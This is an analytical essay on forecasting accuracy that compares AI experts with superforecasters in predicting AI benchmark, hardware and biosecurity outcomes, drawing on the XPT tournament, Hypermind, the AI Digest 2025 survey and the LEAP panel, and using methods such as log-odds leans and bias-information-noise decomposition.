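Much of the error came from misjudging prices at the time of the forecast. In one team, five of the eight forecasters had used an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question's description, and they forecast future prices that were worse than those already available. Cotra had made a similar mistake. Between 2020 and 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18, mostly by correcting her starting point. She had used an old chip, overlooked the discounts that large companies get and assumed that programs would use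 less of a chip's capacity than they did. The XPT question was about retail prices, so her discounted figure isn't strictly comparable with the superforecasters'.

Hadshar found that the combined experts' forecasts were generally closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were. If that was also true of prices, the experts were closer to Epoch AI's estimate too. But this would be weak evidence that they could predict progress, because a forecaster could get close to that estimate with an up-to-date price list.

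Forecasts based on outdated information can easily look biased. A group that starts from last year's figures will forecast too little progress on anything that is improving, even if it estimates the rate of improvement well. The superforecasters had this problem with Minerva in the first stage of the tournament. Checking the current record fixes it, and requires neither expertise nor a more optimistic view of AI.

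### The efficiency table that stopped at 44

The third question is the closest the tournament has to an AI question on which progress was slower than forecast. AlexNet was an image-recognition program that set a record in 2012. Researchers at OpenAI later measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. XPT participants forecast how large this factor would be by the end of 2024 and 2030.

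One team extended the trend and got 382 for 2024. But OpenAI had not updated its table since May 2019. Another team found no submissions on the web page where researchers could submit new results, and took this as a sign that few people were interested in the measure. Forecasters who gave low numbers often assumed that nobody would work on it further.

The answer therefore depends on how the institute would settle the question. If it relied on the table and nobody updated it, the factor would still be 44. If it used a general estimate of progress, the factor could be in the thousands. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Hadshar cites, found in December 2022, after the tournament, that image-recognition programs had been getting about 2.5 times more efficient every year. At that rate, a factor of 44 in May 2019 would grow to more than 7,000 by the end of 2024.

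The combined experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, at least after 2024. Their 90% range for the yearly improvement from 2024 to 2030 was 41% to 70%, compared with 23% to 58% for the superforecasters. If their forecasts for 2024 were also higher, they would be less accurate than the superforecasters if the result was 44 and more accurate if it was 7,000, so the ranking would depend on whether someone updated a web page.

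The team that checked the page found a reason why this number might not change even while AI improved quickly, as a discriminating forecaster should. Hadshar doesn't say whether the teams were superforecasters or experts, so we can't credit either group.

### Slow questions with a single crowd

In the 2021 Hypermind contest, progress was slower than forecast on one AI benchmark, CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack, where the crowd's forecast was about four points too high. This result can't be used to rank groups of forecasters, because only one group forecast the benchmark and the contest didn't separate AI researchers from everyone else. Comparing the crowd's forecasts for CIFAR-10 and MATH could reveal something about how well it distinguished benchmarks with faster progress from those with slower progress, but not whether AI experts would have done better or worse.

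Eli Lifland is the nearest thing to a second forecaster. His forecasts of slower progress than the crowd expected look like a consistent tendency, but he was one entrant and had his own reasons for each forecast.

Progress was also slower than forecast on a Metaculus hardware question, *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, which measured how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. For one date, the community median was about 68 points per dollar, and the community gave only a 2% chance to a result below 40, but the result was below 40. Two other dates resolved at 40.8 and 80.1, so the low result didn't mean that graphics chips had stopped improving for good.

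The community did worse on that date than it would have by spreading its probability evenly over the range. It still got a Peer score of +35.6, but that only compares the median with individuals in the same crowd, so we can't tell from it whether people who knew about chips were less optimistic than the rest.

### The pattern in the available questions

These are the XPT questions for which both a comparison between groups and at least an approximate result are available:

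| Question | Group expecting faster progress | Progress compared with forecasts | More accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | AI experts | Faster | AI experts |
| Olympiad gold medal | AI experts | Faster | AI experts |
| Cost of the largest training run | Experts from all fields | Faster | Experts from all fields |
| Green hydrogen | Climate experts | Slower | Superforecasters |
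| Direct air capture | Climate experts | Slower | Superforecasters |

Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters on every question in the table, and were more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. This is the pattern we would expect if experts simply tended to predict faster progress on everything. If they could tell which questions would see slow progress, their forecasts on those questions should have dropped to about the superforecasters' level or below it, but their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture did not.

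The table fits a general tendency of experts to expect a lot from their own technology. If one group had made all the experts' forecasts, the table would be fairly good evidence of that tendency. But the climate experts made the losing forecasts and the AI experts made most of the winning ones, so it's also possible that the climate experts were overoptimistic about their field while the AI experts had sound reasons for expecting fast progress in theirs. The general tendency is the simpler explanation, since it covers all the rows with one assumption, but the table doesn't rule out the other.

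Katja Grace's 2016 survey is also weak evidence against discrimination, because the AI researchers in it misjudged which parts of AI would progress fastest. However, they weren't the XPT participants, and the survey had no superforecasters to compare them with.

The tournament's anonymized data might allow a better test. Experts could answer questions outside their own field, as many did on the AI questions, so some AI experts probably forecast the price of hydrogen. If they also expected a much lower price than the superforecasters did, that would suggest optimism about technology in general. If their forecasts were at or above the superforecasters' $4.50, their optimism was more specific to AI. Even then, they might have expected fast progress on every AI question.

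## Whether expecting faster progress still paid on later forecasts

Forecasts made after 2022 offer another way to test why the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters. If the only reason was that the experts expected faster progress, that expectation should have helped them less once forecasters in general stopped underestimating AI progress so badly, and hurt their accuracy once forecasters began to overestimate it.

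Suppose one forecaster's medians are too low by an average of e points, and another's are L points higher on every question. The second forecaster's average squared error is smaller by

2Le − L²,

however the misses vary from question to question. If the first forecaster is 15 points too low on average, a lean of 10 points reduces the squared error by 200. At 5 points too low, the lean makes no difference. If the first forecaster is right on average, the lean adds 100.

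### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later published these medians and results for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Record given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
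|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a strong human solution.

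On the four tests scored in percent, the median forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 points. Raising each one by 10 points would still have improved accuracy slightly, but only because of Cybench. On the other three tests, the average miss was 2 points, and the same increase would have made the forecasts less accurate.

Respondents who expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. Epoch AI found that they weren't more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, on a scale where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

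That is what we would see if expecting faster progress makes forecasts more accurate only when everyone else's are too low. But by the standards of 2022, almost everyone in this survey expected fast progress. Half of them expected the machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while the XPT superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, under a different definition, was 2060. So Epoch AI was comparing people who expected fast progress with people who expected very fast progress, and a group with the superforecasters' 2022 outlook might have done much worse than either.

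The survey also doesn't repeat the earlier comparison between experts and generalists. AI Digest recruited people through X, its newsletter and its own networks. Most respondents (73%) reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, but Epoch AI compared scores by timelines, not by experience.

The respondents judged their own uncertainty about benchmarks well. The 80% intervals they gave contained the result about 81% of the time across the five tests.

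Respondents were worse at predicting which tests would improve most. Their median forecasts implied that models would eliminate 73% of their errors on SWE-bench Verified and only 42% on Cybench. In fact Cybench improved most, with 72% of errors eliminated, compared with 58% on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had thought that AI companies would avoid publishing strong hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. AI Digest had also given respondents an outdated record score for Cybench, because it didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Adding the crowd's expected gain of 27 points to that score gives a forecast score of 72%, which halves the miss.

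### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. OpenAI reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%.

The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high. Raising both medians by 10 points would have reduced the squared error of the earlier one by about 500 and increased that of the later one by about 300, even though both groups were forecasting the same question within the same few weeks.

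Some of the overshoot came from a change of measurement. Anyone who started from 24% started too high, because that was OpenAI's own figure, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

A comparison between groups can be misleading if one group made its forecasts a few weeks earlier or followed the news less closely, as with Minerva in 2022.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

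Cotra, whose 2020 report had put the cost of the largest training runs too high, registered her answers to the AI Digest survey on December 13, about a week before o3. She finished third out of the 421. She overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, as she reported in Planned Obsolescence, and was somewhat too high on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Yet her forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was far too low, at $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. (Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times twelve.)

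The other respondents made the same mistake about revenue, and their median forecast was $16 billion. AI Digest had told them that revenue was $4.7 billion, but most of that was an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. Cotra had multiplied the figure she was given by a growth rate. The same multiple applied to $6.4 billion gives about $23 billion, so the old figure accounts for a little under half of her error. The rest came from underestimating growth.

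Cotra's errors therefore went in both directions. Expecting slower progress would have improved most of her benchmark forecasts but made her revenue forecast even worse. She noted that the usual belief is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

In January 2026 she published new forecasts, and this time she was too cautious. She expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from just under five hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were already much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

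She had also listed ten milestones, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Reviewing them in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But the speed varied a lot by subject:

- Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem, to which she had given 80%. AI had also found enough new theorems that she considered a 20% milestone, writing a paper fit for a top journal, met in spirit, though some people doubted that AI could explain the results well enough.
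- Video games were somewhat ahead. Claude had finished two Pokémon games.
- Making short films and organizing events were roughly on schedule. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

Expecting faster progress on everything would have improved Cotra's mathematics forecasts but not the ones about parties and weddings. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so expecting faster progress would probably have helped less in general than it did on her list.

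Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

### Two forecasts about biology

In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, both experts and superforecasters expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent said after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within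 months of the survey.

*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The institute reported no advantage for the superforecasters' dates. It says that both groups expected to wait until at least 2030, and it gives no separate median for the superforecasters. Both groups were therefore off by about five years or more, so a difference of a year or two between them would hardly matter. The experts knew about viruses but not necessarily about AI, so their error doesn't count against the XPT's AI experts.

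In a second study, AI helped less than forecasters expected. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half the comparison was a group with internet access only, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the shares of novices who completed all three core tasks:

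| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median was between the other two. The superforecasters did best, as they had on green hydrogen and carbon capture. They expected almost the same benefit from AI as the virologists did, so that expectation explains little of the difference in accuracy. The superforecasters' medians rise by 8 points when AI is added, and the virologists' by 10. The virologists had mainly overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory, since 23 points of their 35-point error for the AI group were already in their forecast for people without AI.

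The samples were small, and the differences between group medians weren't statistically significant, though the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran. They also ranked individuals on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters, a third of all the superforecasters, and five biosecurity experts, about a tenth of the experts. This difference makes luck a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' greater accuracy.

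The AI Digest respondents, by contrast, underestimated AI in biology. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, though AI Digest had earlier said that a change in OpenAI's rating system would make the question impossible to settle. A forecaster could easily have expected too little progress on the written virology test and OpenAI's rating but too much in the laboratory trial, and adjusting every forecast in the same direction can't correct both errors.

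### The panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger comparison in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute plans to survey the panel's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters every month for three years. The experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts because they include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from industry.

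The groups differed little in the first three months of forecasts. Where they did disagree, the experts expected more progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). They had also expected more in 2022.

By the following spring, the order had reversed on some questions. The figures below come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken between April 20 and May 11 of that year. The first two rows are about how long a human expert takes to do software tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

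| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI manages eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Forecasters answering the last question had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress, so a three-year gap may not reflect a disagreement about AI.

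The superforecasters still expected less than the experts when the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

This matters for the 2022 ranking because it shows that superforecasters don't always expect slower progress. Their low forecasts in the XPT may have reflected what they believed about AI at the time, and other people with similar records now believe something different. Superforecasters therefore won't necessarily lose again if AI moves faster than expected.

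These later studies cannot show whether the XPT's AI experts could tell which benchmarks would move fast. In the AI Digest results, expecting fast progress no longer made forecasts more accurate on one set of benchmarks, which fits the view that the experts had only expected faster progress in general. But experts who knew which benchmarks would move fast could have kept their lead in 2025, and nobody scored a comparable group of experts against superforecasters on those benchmarks.

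LEAP has the right groups for such a comparison, but the institute's spring report contains no accuracy scores for them. The forecasts for the end of 2026 won't show which group is more accurate, because the two medians are six minutes apart. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8. The question about eight-hour tasks is more useful. If AI can complete them by 2028, the superforecasters' median will have been closer, and the group that expected faster progress will again have been more accurate.

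## What ranking remains when the shared error is removed

Most of the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, so part of each group's error was an error that every group made. A simple model separates this part from the rest. If a group's error on a question is its forecast minus the result, then

error = shared part + lean + remainder.

The shared part of the error depends only on the question, and the lean depends only on the group. The remainder is the error that these two don't explain. It includes random error and the effect of discrimination, which raises a group's forecasts on some questions and lowers them on others.

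Economists have long split up forecast errors in this way. *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data* (Davies and Lahiri, 1995) separates errors caused by shocks that affect all forecasters from errors peculiar to each one. For example, a recession that nobody expects makes everyone's growth forecasts too high. The paper studies nearly sixteen years of the Blue Chip survey, in which professional forecasters predict the American economy.

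ForecastBench, which compares how well AI systems and people predict real events, applies the same idea to scores. At launch, it used plain Brier scores (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). These became unfair once forecasters answered different questions, because some had easier ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the replacement, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For questions about data such as inflation rates, ForecastBench jointly estimates an effect for each forecaster and each question. For questions from prediction markets, it uses the market price's Brier score as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's score.

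The adjustment makes a large difference when the questions differ. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute simulated forecasters and compared several scores with the forecasters' true ranking. The correlation was 0.91 for the adjusted score and 0.64 for the plain one.

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, so comparing them doesn't require the adjustment. It would matter for comparing groups from different contests, such as the AI experts and the Hypermind crowd, who can be compared indirectly through Steinhardt's forecasts. Hypermind's July 2022 median for the next year's MATH record was 9 points below his, while the experts' median for 2024 was within a point of his. Together, these differences put the experts' forecasts about 8 points above Hypermind's. This comparison depends on one person's forecasts of one benchmark,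 whereas ForecastBench makes such indirect comparisons through many AI models and hundreds of questions.

### What subtraction can and can't change

Suppose two groups forecast a record with errors of −30 and −20 points. Subtracting their average error, −25, leaves −5 and +5. The second group's number is still higher, but the two errors are now the same size, so they no longer show which group was more accurate. This happens with any two groups, whatever their errors were.

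With a third group, subtracting the average error can produce the wrong ranking. If the three groups missed by −30, −20 and −10 points, the average error is −20, and subtracting it leaves −10, 0 and +10. The middle group now appears to have made no error, although it missed by 20 points and the third group missed by only 10.

Subtracting the shared error from forecasters' scores avoids this problem but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves this for a measure that subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. On a given question, the price's score is the same for everyone, so subtracting it shifts all the forecasters by the same amount. The resulting order matched the Brier order in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds.

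If the groups answered the same questions, the most accurate group is still the most accurate after the shared error is removed. The AI experts are still ahead of the superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions. To learn more, we need either a reference from outside the groups or questions on which the shared error went in both directions.

Comparing forecasters with an outside reference can show whether they did well as a group, which a ranking alone can't. On ForecastBench, a forecaster who just submits the market price on the due date gets an adjusted score of zero on market questions. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. The superforecasters' median did better, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the price's 0.100 on 57 questions.

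How accurate the experts look on the XPT's benchmark questions depends on the baseline. On MATH, their median was far more accurate than a forecast of no change but less accurate than a simple extension of the trend. With either baseline, they were still more accurate than the superforecasters.

The XPT's four AI results all surprised forecasters in the same direction, so they can't show whether a group that tends to forecast high would still be more accurate when forecasting high gives no advantage. Testing that would require questions with errors in both directions.

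The model also assumes that a surprising question affects everyone equally, which isn't quite true. Dominus estimated that when the market price's squared error rises, the average forecaster's rises only about two-thirds as much. Benchmark scores have a similar problem near the top of the scale. A group that expects a score of 95% can be at most 5 points too low, while a group that expects 60% can be 40 points too low.

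### One number for the experts' lead

Percentage points are an awkward measure for probabilities as well. Raising a forecast from 2% to 12% multiplies the probability by six, while raising one from 40% to 50% increases it by only a quarter. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, suit the comparison better. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and never produces a probability above 100%.

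When we subtract one group's error from the other's, the shared error and the actual result both cancel, leaving only the difference between their forecasts. The table uses the Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities for the four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' lead in log-odds | Superforecasters after adding the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.98 | 26% |
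| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.46 | 21% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.12 | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.39 | 7.5% |

The experts' lead ranges from 6 percentage points on the Olympiad to 23 on QuALITY, but it is fairly steady in log-odds. The average is 1.23 before rounding, and no question differs from it by more than 0.26.

Adding 1.23 to a forecast's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 3.4. The last column shows the superforecasters' four forecasts after this adjustment. They differ from the experts' by about 3 points on average, down from 15, and their mean is 25.2%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. So a superforecaster who had learned nothing new about any particular test, but had multiplied the odds of every AI outcome by 3.4, would have done about as well as the experts.

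The small differences that remain are probably noise. Suppose seven experts answered the MATH question. If one had raised their forecast by 30 points, the group's average would have risen by 4.3 points and its lead by 0.24, almost as much as the largest difference from the average lead.

In this calculation, log-odds of zero would mean that the result fell in the middle of a group's expectations. Across the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged −2.07 and the experts −0.89. Because the experts made higher forecasts, their shortfall was a little under half the superforecasters', and that 0.89 is the error both groups shared.

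A single lean toward higher probabilities therefore reproduces nearly the whole gap, but this doesn't prove that the experts couldn't tell which milestones AI would reach. All four events happened, so the table would look the same even if the experts had known which milestones AI would miss and had given those the same low probabilities as the superforecasters did. To rule this out, we would need both groups' forecasts for similar AI milestones that weren't reached.

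One such comparison may come in 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The experts' lead is 2.3 in log-odds, or at least 1.8 allowing for rounding, which is larger than their lead on any of the four outcomes that have resolved. If Bostrom makes no such statement, the experts' odds will have exceeded the superforecasters' most on the milestone that failed, which is the opposite of discrimination. Even this would be weak evidence, though, because only five experts answered.

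The experts' other forecasts also seem to reflect a general lean toward expecting large effects from AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave higher probabilities than other participants to outcomes such as very rapid economic growth.

The experts gave the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes are treated as independent, these ratios multiply to about 65, and someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI better would then be more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

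But multiplying the probabilities treats the four outcomes as independent. That would mean the superforecasters gave all four together about a 1 in 32,000 chance, and few people who made those four forecasts would have agreed. If language models improved quickly, all four became likely. In the extreme case, where the other three were certain to happen whenever AI won Olympiad gold, the chance of all four equals the chance of gold. The superforecasters put that at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 3.7 than to 65.

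The benchmark ratios are also weak because they probably use each group's probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, a threshold nobody chose in advance. A proper likelihood ratio would compare how much probability each group put near the actual score, and it could be larger or smaller than the ratio given here.

### Did anyone predict the order?

Comparing the progress a group expected on several benchmarks with the progress that followed can test discrimination even if every forecast event happened. Adding ten points to every forecast doesn't change which benchmark a group expected to gain most, so the test removes a group's lean toward high or low forecasts as well as the shared error.

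The 2021 Hypermind contest covered four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. The crowd expected the MMLU record to gain about 7 points by June 2022 and the MATH record about 6. MMLU actually gained 18 and MATH 43, so the crowd was wrong about which would gain more.

The crowd also ranked the two benchmarks in the wrong order when progress is measured by the share of errors removed. It expected errors to fall by 6% on MATH and 15% on MMLU, but they fell by 47% and 35%.

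CIFAR-10 under attack fits the same pattern. Its record was 66.6% in June 2022, so it was at most that when the contest opened. The crowd forecast 70.4%, so it expected progress to remove at least 11% of the errors, nearly twice the share it expected on MATH. To have improved as much as MATH did, CIFAR-10 would have had to start below 38%, and the crowd's forecast would then have been very strange. So the crowd expected less progress on MATH than on MMLU or CIFAR-10, but MATH improved more than either. The forecast for Something Something v2 was close to the result, so it is weak evidence either way.

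This apparent failure of discrimination depends on the date of one announcement. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, MATH scores would not have risen by the deadline, and the crowd would have had these two in the right order.

A year later the Hypermind crowd reversed its view and expected MATH to gain nearly three times as many points as MMLU, but the two gains were almost equal. The crowd may have expected the larger gain on whichever benchmark had jumped more recently.

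The AI Digest survey for 2025 allows a slightly larger test, with four benchmarks scored in percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The rank correlation between the median forecasts and the actual results is 0 if we rank the benchmarks by points gained and 0.2 if we rank them by errors removed, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Four benchmarks are far too few for a precise estimate, but these low correlations came from forecasters who had much experience of AI and predicted the overall amount of progress well.

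The published XPT results include too few medians to run the same test on the tournament's groups, and the groups' probabilities offer only an indirect clue. The Olympiad and MMLU results surprised the superforecasters most, and the experts' lead in log-odds was also largest on those two. We would expect this if the experts had known where the superforecasters were most mistaken.

However, this pattern would occur by chance one time in six. Random error in the superforecasters' averages could also produce it. If their average on a question was unusually low, the result would look more surprising to them and the experts' lead would look larger.

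### Is a justified lean a kind of skill?

There is a good case for giving the experts credit, even though their advantage so far looks mostly like a general tendency to expect faster progress. How fast a field is moving may be the most important fact about it, and anyone forecasting a benchmark two years ahead has to estimate that speed. In 2022 the experts' estimate was better than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters had months to study the same published results and could read the experts' arguments, but they still expected too little progress.

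Research on forecasting also suggests that getting the average level right is one of the hardest parts of forecasting. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of improving forecasts about world politics: training people in probability, putting them in teams, and selecting the best of them. All three reduced random error, but only teamwork clearly reduced the tendency to be too high or too low overall. They suggest that avoiding this tendency may require forecasters to choose a suitable group of past events and gather data on it to estimate how often similar events happen.

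The experts' lean toward fast progress improves their forecasts only while AI advances about as fast as they expect. Consider events that superforecasters call 10% likely. Multiplying their odds by 3.4 raises the forecast to about 28%. By the Brier score, the higher forecast is better if more than 19% of such events happen, and worse if fewer do. The experts' lean could therefore help only if the superforecasters' unlikely AI events happened about twice as often as the superforecasters expected. The experts were more accurate on all four resolved questions, but somebody who expects fast progress in every technology would have leaned the same way and been less accurate on hydrogen.

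A general lean toward expecting faster progress also doesn't help people choose between projects. Someone deciding whether to prepare first for AI that can prove theorems or AI that can run a laboratory needs to know which will come sooner. A forecaster who raises the odds of both by the same factor tells them only that both may come early.

Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is more about what counts as skill than about the experts. If the experts had good reasons to expect fast progress, their tendency to predict it reflected knowledge. But they knew one thing, so it should count as one success, not four. It would be more impressive if they had also lowered their expectations when progress slowed and raised them when it sped up. We can't tell from the four outcomes whether they did, because the forecasts ended in October 2022 and nobody scored a later set from the same people.

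The published record also contains too little about the experts' reasons. Steinhardt explained why he expected the MATH record to rise, and he could later check most of his explanation against what happened. The XPT's participants wrote arguments too, but it's often unclear from the summaries whether a superforecaster or an expert made a given point. That makes it hard to distinguish experts who had worked out the pace of progress from those who were already convinced it would be fast.

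### What individual forecasts could add

Satopää and colleagues developed a method that goes beyond comparing group averages by dividing a forecaster's performance into bias, information and noise. They explain the three with an example in which forecasters give the probability that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. Without any further knowledge, the right answer is 25%.

Suppose forecasters are estimating the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in a row. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This variation is information because it follows the outcome. Another forecaster hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This person also says 0% half the time and 50% half the time, but the variation is noise because it has no connection to the outcome. A third wrongly thinks the coin lands heads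 60% of the time and always says 36%, which is bias.

For real events, the method assumes that a hidden number Z* decides what happens, and that the event occurs if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression Z of this number. If Z* has average μ* and variance 1, then

- Z has average μ* + μ, where μ is the forecaster's bias
- Z and Z* have covariance γ, which measures information and runs from 0 to 1
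- Z has variance γ + δ, where δ is noise
- the forecast probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The last line assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and neither could be detected in their forecasts.

A lean is a difference in bias between groups, and discrimination is close to information in the method's terms. The Φ scale differs slightly from log-odds, but the choice between them doesn't matter much for the XPT. On the Φ scale, the experts' lead on the four outcomes ranges from 0.53 to 0.79, which is about as steady as before.

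In the geopolitical forecasts that Satopää and colleagues studied, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08 a month before the answer was known, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. About half of this advantage came from lower noise (more consistent forecasts), about a third from lower bias, and the rest from better information.

This may explain some of what happened in the XPT. The institute's figures are group averages, and averaging removes noise from everyone's forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Comparing averages therefore gives superforecasters little credit for their main strength, which is making less noisy forecasts. A typical superforecaster may have done better against a typical AI expert than the superforecasters' average did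 against the experts' average.

The caution that reduced the superforecasters' bias on geopolitical questions may have made their AI forecasts less accurate. Only about 19% of the geopolitical questions ended in a change from the status quo. Most groups gave change too much probability, while the superforecasters were about right. Being slow to predict change helped on those questions, but it would make forecasts of AI progress too low. No one has tested whether this is why the superforecasters underestimated AI.

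*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same method to language models trained with different scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier score gained the most information, while more of the improvement in a model trained on another rule came from lower bias. A total score can therefore improve because forecasts contain more information or because they are less biased.

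The method can't be used on the XPT's AI forecasts because four questions are too few. Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison, and they consider it difficult, arguably impossible, to separate bias from noise on a single event. They also assume that events are largely independent. Forecasts for different events in their data had an average correlation of 0.12, but forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are probably much more strongly correlated.

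The experts' lead of about 1.23 might reflect a view that most of them shared, or it might come from two or three people who gave very high probabilities on all four questions. The averages would be the same in both cases, but the individual forecasts in the institute's anonymized data should show which it was, without any new results. If a few people account for the lead, it is weak evidence about AI experts as a group.

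### The cases side by side

The last column of this table gives the best available explanation of each ranking. "Shared error" is the error that even the most accurate group made.

| Forecasts | Shared error | Most accurate first | Lean or discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind in 2021, for June 2022 | 38 points too low on MATH, 10 on MMLU | Only one crowd | Poor discrimination, but one day later the order would have been right |
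| Three forecasts in mid-2022, for June 2023 | Little on MATH, about 4 points too low on MMLU | Metaculus and Steinhardt, then Hypermind | Mostly a lean: Hypermind was 9 points lower than Steinhardt on both |
| XPT benchmarks | 0.89 too low in log-odds | AI experts, superforecasters | One lean fits, and discrimination is untested |
| XPT Olympiad gold | Neither group above 9% | AI experts, superforecasters | The same lean fits |
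| Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad | Neither above 16% by much | Yudkowsky, Christiano | One event can't separate them |
| XPT cost of the largest training run | At least $20 million too low | Experts from all fields, superforecasters | Fits a lean |
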